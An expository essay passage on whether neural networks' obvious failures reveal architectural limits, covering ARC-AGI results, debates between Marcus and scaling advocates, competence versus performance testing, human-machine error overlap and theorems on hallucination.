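Very small networks provide the best evidence that these failures are not simply due to too few parameters. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. It learned from the practice puzzles and the solved examples in the test puzzles, and solved 44 percent of the public test set. That set appears somewhat easier than the one used for the official scores, since o3 also did better on it. Still, a transformer far smaller than GPT-4o solved many more of the puzzles because it was trained on puzzles of this kind, including the solved examples in the test. The main obstacle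 for GPT-4o therefore cannot have been its architecture or its size.

### The second version

Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. According to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*, early data suggested that o3 might score below 30 percent on it even with heavy computation, while a smart person would still score above 95 percent. The winner of the 2025 competition, which limits hardware, scored 24 percent.

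Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner reached 91.25 percent in December 2026 and that three other teams passed 85 percent. Frieder (2026) describes one of the top systems in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. Several copies of an open model with 176 billion parameters write programs that turn the first grid into the second, and test them on the solved examples. Another step inspects and revises their answers. The best version scored 87.22 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design, training and inference choices and says no single one was decisive.

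A better underlying model surely helped too, so scale may have contributed to the rise. But a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, though the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

### Games without instructions

People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The best AI systems scored below 1 percent when the benchmark appeared, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, the leading scores had risen to 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

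Astra's 62.7 percent comes from the standard set-up, in which the model keeps only its written notes from one request to the next and loses the rest of its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also describes a second set-up, in which the software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses it when it gets too long. Astra scored 99.9 percent in that set-up.

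The two headline figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Comparing like with like hardly changes the picture:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal when the model kept losing its earlier thoughts, but made no difference when those thoughts were preserved. Preserving them also cut the cost of the whole test at maximum effort from $26,000 to about $17,000, because the model did not have to work everything out again.

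The software accounts for the last 37 points of Astra's top score but not the rest, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the top score to it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published about five weeks before Astra's results, describes the same kind of change for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tripling Sol's 7.8 percent in the standard set-up would give about 23 percent, far below Astra's score with notes alone. OpenAI may have started from a different score, but the software clearly did not raise Sol to Astra's level.

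The cause of the jump from 7.8 to 62.7 percent is unknown, because OpenAI has not disclosed how the two models differ in size, training or design. Scale may explain most of it or hardly any. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and tracked the game's state in its own shorthand. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, feels vindicated by this but adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

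By December, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent when its reasoning was preserved between requests and 70.3 percent in the standard set-up, where it was not. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard set-up, at 81.2 percent. Many of the remaining failures in that set-up therefore result from the model losing its reasoning between requests rather than from a limit on what its network can work out.

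### Chollet's reading

Chollet called the o3 result "a surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that it should change everyone's intuitions about AI. Pixel Magazine reports that after Astra, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved up his forecast for human-level general intelligence. His foundation has mostly credited new methods rather than larger models. ARC Prize (2025) associates 2024 with reasoning systems and 2025 with refinement loops, in which a program repeatedly improves a candidate answer, and it still thought new ideas were necessary.

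ARC Prize designs each version around what current systems can't do, which partly explains why scores start near zero even after models have improved on the previous one. The time models take to master a version is more informative. Models took about five years to master the first, while scores on the third rose from below 1 percent to nearly 100 in six months. The foundation is now working on a fourth version for early 2027, which is supposed to test whether a system can invent new ideas. Many people would find that hard too, so a low score may no longer be an obvious failure.

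## Whether an obvious failure shows a limit

Whenever developers fix a known failure, critics can usually find another. Many people conclude that neural networks lack something that no amount of training will give them. Written out, the argument is:

1. People find the task trivial.
2. The network fails at it.
3. A system that fails at a trivial task lacks the ability that the task requires.
4. If a very large network still lacks such a basic ability, its design cannot supply it.
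5. So the failure shows an architectural limit.

The first two statements are usually easy to check. The dispute is about whether a network that fails at a task lacks the ability to do it, and whether lacking the ability means the design is at fault.

### The case for limits

Marcus, in *Deep Learning* (2018), warned that the field might be approaching a limit. Much of his evidence came from small changes to familiar tasks. DeepMind had trained a network to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A popular video credited the network with realising that it should dig a tunnel through the wall, but a more efficient successor failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Marcus concluded that such networks had learned what to do in a narrow set of situations without learning what a wall or a paddle is.

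In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), Marcus discussed a network that labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow. He called this "a revealing mistake", because snow often surrounds a snowplow but is not part of what makes it one. He proposed combining networks with symbol manipulation, in which a rule such as x = y + 2 applies to every value of y, including values that never came up in training.

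The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell puts more weight on how uneven the models' abilities are. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the name for this, "jagged intelligence", to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell writes that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, but this isn't true of language models. In one arithmetic problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 whatever the size of the kiwis. Adding such irrelevant remarks made several models do much worse.

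Mitchell writes that this inconsistency "arguably results from the intrinsic limitations of LLMs". Her main reason is that people learn by acting on the world and caring about the results, whereas language models learn by passively predicting text. She quotes a 2022 essay in which Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long the training lasted.

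Song, Han and Goodman (2026) surveyed hundreds of reports of such errors in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They describe failures that appear across many different tasks as usually "intrinsic to LLM architectures". For example, earlier information disrupts a model's recall of later updates far more than it disrupts a person's, and models keep following a learned pattern after the context has changed.

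These authors mean different things by a limit. Marcus means operations missing from the architecture, LeCun and Browning mean the training data, and Mitchell means how the system learns, so a transformer that learned from richer experience might escape the last two limits. Song and colleagues name some architectural causes, such as the rule that each position may attend only to earlier ones, which makes a model sensitive to the order of information. But they also list the next-token objective, human biases in the training text and the preferences of the people who rate answers, all of which a developer could change without changing the architecture.

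### The case for scale

"The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the best-known argument for scale. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build human knowledge of the task into their systems. Each time, general methods based on search and learning overtook those systems as computers became faster. On this view, adding a special part for counting mugs would help for a while and then hinder further progress.

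Sutton's examples are a historical pattern, not a proof, and they support general methods rather than any particular architecture. A design that makes better use of computation could outperform the transformer. The essay therefore supports relying on scale over hand-built knowledge more than it supports scaling up today's networks.

In 2020, after many experiments with GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen made the narrower point that a good answer proves a model has some piece of knowledge, but a bad answer doesn't prove the model lacks it, because a different prompt might have brought it out. The point holds for architecture, since a single clear success shows that the design can do the task. But it doesn't support scaling, because a larger network may not fix a failure caused by the prompt.

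### How the predictions turned out

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that later versions of GPT quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had probably gone up, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away.

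Some of Marcus's more specific claims have not held up. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, such as "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Lake and Baroni's small transformer has since worked out the meanings of invented words from a few examples, and even the smallest GPT-3 could use a fact it had just read in the prompt.

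Marcus was more accurate about scale alone. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he argued that adding more data and chips had failed to produce artificial general intelligence. The scores on Chollet's puzzles fit this claim, since scale alone had improved them little. But they don't show that the architecture was at fault, and DeepSeek-R1 improved greatly on V3 without a new architecture.

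His prediction that AI would need hybrids of networks and symbols is hard to judge. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he counts AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a hybrid. Language models that write and run programs also use symbols, but they learned to write those programs from text, without anyone building the programs' rules into the network.

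Marcus's reply to Alexander also has a weakness. If his claim about the underlying problem would stand even after developers fixed every example, it predicts only that somebody will find new ones. To make it testable, Marcus would have to name a kind of task that stays hard however large the network gets.

### Having an ability and failing anyway

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

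Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied this to neural networks. Babies drop their toys as though they didn't expect them to fall. But they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they do seem to expect unsupported things to fall, and they may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well. Firestone argues that networks deserve equally careful tests, and draws three rules from earlier experiments:

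- Give the machine human limits. In the experiment with briefly flashed pictures, the alterations had to fool networks that received each picture through a model of the human retina. An alteration that made the networks see a cat as a dog then also added dog-like features that people could see.
- Give people the machine's limits. An image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that a picture shows nothing. When people had to choose from such labels for meaningless patterns, they picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.
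- Suit the task to each. People can recognise a small piece of a photograph until it shrinks past a certain size, and then they suddenly can't. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had selected the pieces using people. With pieces selected using networks, the networks' accuracy dropped just as suddenly.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) extends the argument to language models. One study had found that people were better than models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

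A model can also fail because of how researchers question it. They can ask whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or check which one the model gives a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test because they don't have to understand a question about grammar. In other cases, two methods inside a network interfere with each other. A small transformer trained on a form of addition had already developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still caused errors on new problems.

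It can be hard to tell whether the cause of a failure is unrelated to the ability being tested. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes how Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on letter puzzles. If "abcd" becomes "abce", for example, then "ijkl" should become "ijkm". With a reordered alphabet, people still did well but the models got worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to draw analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the reordered alphabet forces the model to count positions, which language models do badly without running a program.

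Webb's reply may support the claim that the models can draw analogies, but it concedes that they can't count along a row of letters, which is another obvious failure because a child can do it. Blaming a failure on an unrelated cause often leaves a failure in a different ability that needs its own explanation.

### A difference that looked deep

Firestone also looked for a failure that would persist under fair testing. He chose the task of judging whether two shapes are the same or different, which ducklings and bees can learn. Other researchers had trained nine convolutional networks on pairs of abstract shapes, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one version that people learn from six examples, a million examples did not help the best network. The test did not seem to give people an advantage that would explain this, so Firestone considered the difference probably deep, though he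 allowed that another test might show otherwise.

Three years later, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, repeated the experiment. A convolutional network and a vision transformer, both trained from scratch on outlines they call squiggles, again did no better than chance. The researchers then took networks with the same two designs that had already been through CLIP's training on pictures and captions, and trained them on the same task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on objects the networks had not seen before:

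| Architecture | Trained on pairs of | Squiggles | Written characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | squiggles | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| Transformer | squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Transformer | photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The convolutional design could evidently represent the solution, but it needed different earlier training to learn it. In the last row, a transformer trained on photographed objects is perfect on new ones but guesses on squiggles, perhaps because it compares colours and textures, which the squiggles don't have. Someone whose only test was that network on squiggles would wrongly conclude that it had no concept of sameness.

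More recent models can also match things by more abstract relations, and larger models do this better. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), two pictures sometimes had only their number of objects in common, as with three red squares and three blue triangles. In each of three families of open models, the larger model matched pictures by number 30 to 73 percentage points more often than the smaller one. Three leading models with perfect scores on patterns of colour and size still made mistakes on number.

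### When nothing could refute the reply

After any failure, a defender can say that the model has the ability and that another prompt might bring it out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results depend so heavily on the prompt and the examples that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system can't perform a dangerous task. Assuming that a hidden ability may exist makes sense for safety, but it doesn't help explain obvious failures, because no result could count against it.

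The reply becomes testable if the defender names the unrelated cause and predicts what will happen without it. Lampinen's claim that the models lacked practice would have failed if adding a few examples to the prompt had changed nothing. Millière and Rathkopf add that the cause has to lie in parts of the system that don't explain its success. They treat both success and failure as evidence, which later findings can overturn.

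Repeated attempts also put a limit on how often a hidden success can occur. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, its true success rate is, with 95 percent confidence, at most about

3/n

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses 128 attempts, which gives an upper limit of 2.3 percent on the success rate. This limit applies only to that prompt and that way of running the model, but anyone who claims the model has the ability must still say which other conditions would bring it out.

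Another approach is to state beforehand what the ability requires. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions when it "tries". *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordering items from a set of comparisons. To count as competent, a model has to solve the whole family of problems that follow the same rule, including longer and differently worded ones. Chain of thought and reinforcement learning raised scores, but substantial failures remained.

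A standard this strict could rule out people too, since few could order fifty names in their heads. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an inflated view of human ability. It would be inconsistent to excuse people's slips as performance errors while treating every slip by a model as proof that it lacks the ability.

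Even looking inside a network may not give a simple answer to whether it has an ability. Tsiokos found that a small network can hold a quantity in a readable form without computing it exactly, or compute it exactly without passing it on to the final prediction. An ability that rarely shows in the network's answers is of little use to someone who relies on them.

### Mistakes that would look absurd to another mind

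People also fail at tasks that would be trivial for a different kind of system. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. A program that measures the lines by counting pixels would find them equal.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, compare the odd errors of networks to human illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They argue that intelligence has many dimensions, so one bizarre error reveals a blind spot but little about the network's other abilities. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a model has broad abilities.

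The comparison does not rule out architectural causes. An illusion that persists even after someone measures the figure probably comes from the way human vision works. People can get around it with a ruler, much as a language model can get around hidden letters by running a program. An error can therefore reflect a limit of one component without limiting what the whole system can do.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measured how much the errors of people and networks overlap. They used existing results from people and networks sorting photographs into 16 categories under 65 kinds and strengths of distortion, such as blur or low contrast. They grouped the distortions by how much each reduced people's accuracy, so that each comparison used pictures of similar difficulty for people.

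One of their measures, error consistency, shows whether two observers get the same pictures wrong more often than their accuracy alone would predict:

consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80 percent of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 percent of the pictures, their consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

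Networks were typically more accurate than people on clear pictures, but no network came close to being as consistent with people overall as people were with one another. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently similar to people. On mildly distorted pictures, several networks chose wrong labels that resembled people's. The remaining gap suggests that networks and people rely on partly different features. It doesn't show whether the networks' architecture or their training is responsible, because the models differed in both.

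If networks and people make different errors, many of the networks' errors will look absurd, whatever their cause. An error doesn't seem obvious to people who would have made it themselves. Collections of obvious failures therefore leave out the mistakes that networks and people share, and the errors they include seem stranger than networks' errors overall.

A task can also feel easy without being simple. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people work out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered scene without noticing the extremely complex processing this takes. This may be why so many obvious failures involve pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about scenes, attributes 53 percent of models' failures to misperceiving something visible, 41 percent to not inferring something hidden, and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. When at least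 five models failed a task, typically 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason. This suggests a shared cause, but that cause could be the models' training data or methods rather than their design.

An error's obviousness is a poor guide to how deep its cause lies. Miscounting the r's in a word looks ridiculous, but the main cause is partly a choice of tokeniser that developers can reverse. The best-supported theorem about transformers concerns tracking cups through a long series of shuffles, a task at which most people would also fail.

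### Theorems that guarantee errors

Some researchers argue that mathematics already proves that language models will always make mistakes. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model must sometimes hallucinate, by which they mean give an answer that differs from the correct one. The general theorem of Mohsin and colleagues rests on a version of this proof, in which the correct answer to each question contradicts the model with the same number:

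| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | no |

Every model gets at least the answer in bold wrong. The argument applies to every architecture, and it would also apply to people if a computer could in principle reproduce their answers. But it doesn't rule out a model that always counts the r's in "strawberry" correctly, or one that correctly answers every question anyone will ever ask.

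Mohsin and colleagues add that each model can be made to fail on infinitely many questions. The claim is true, but their printed proof doesn't establish it. The proof has to select every model infinitely often, but its formula for choosing a model, k mod (k + 1), always equals k, so each model comes up only once. Selecting models in the order 1, then 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3, and so on would fix the proof.

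Another of their theorems uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Any computer program that always answers yes or no, including a language model, must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. People have no method that always works either, and they don't find these questions trivial.

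Their theorem about arbitrary facts is more relevant to everyday use. If the answers to m yes-or-no questions are random and unrelated, such as whether each of m strangers was born on an even date, a learner has to see each answer, so the number of examples it needs grows at least in proportion to m. People have the same limit, but they usually admit when they don't know a stranger's birthday.

Adam Kalai and colleagues addressed this difference in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Their theorem implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match frequencies in its training text and that the model gives a date when asked. They stress that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can say that it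 doesn't know.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models still guess because of how they are scored. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would lose 2.6 points on average, and a model would gain by guessing only if it was more than 75 percent sure. Changing the scoring would not require a new architecture or a larger network.

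This result does predict confident false statements about obscure facts, a failure that people notice. It has much less to do with mistakes about mugs or letters, where the answer follows from the picture or the word itself. Kalai and colleagues treat miscounted letters as a separate kind of error that comes from a poor model of the task, and note that DeepSeek-R1 avoids it by spelling the word out.
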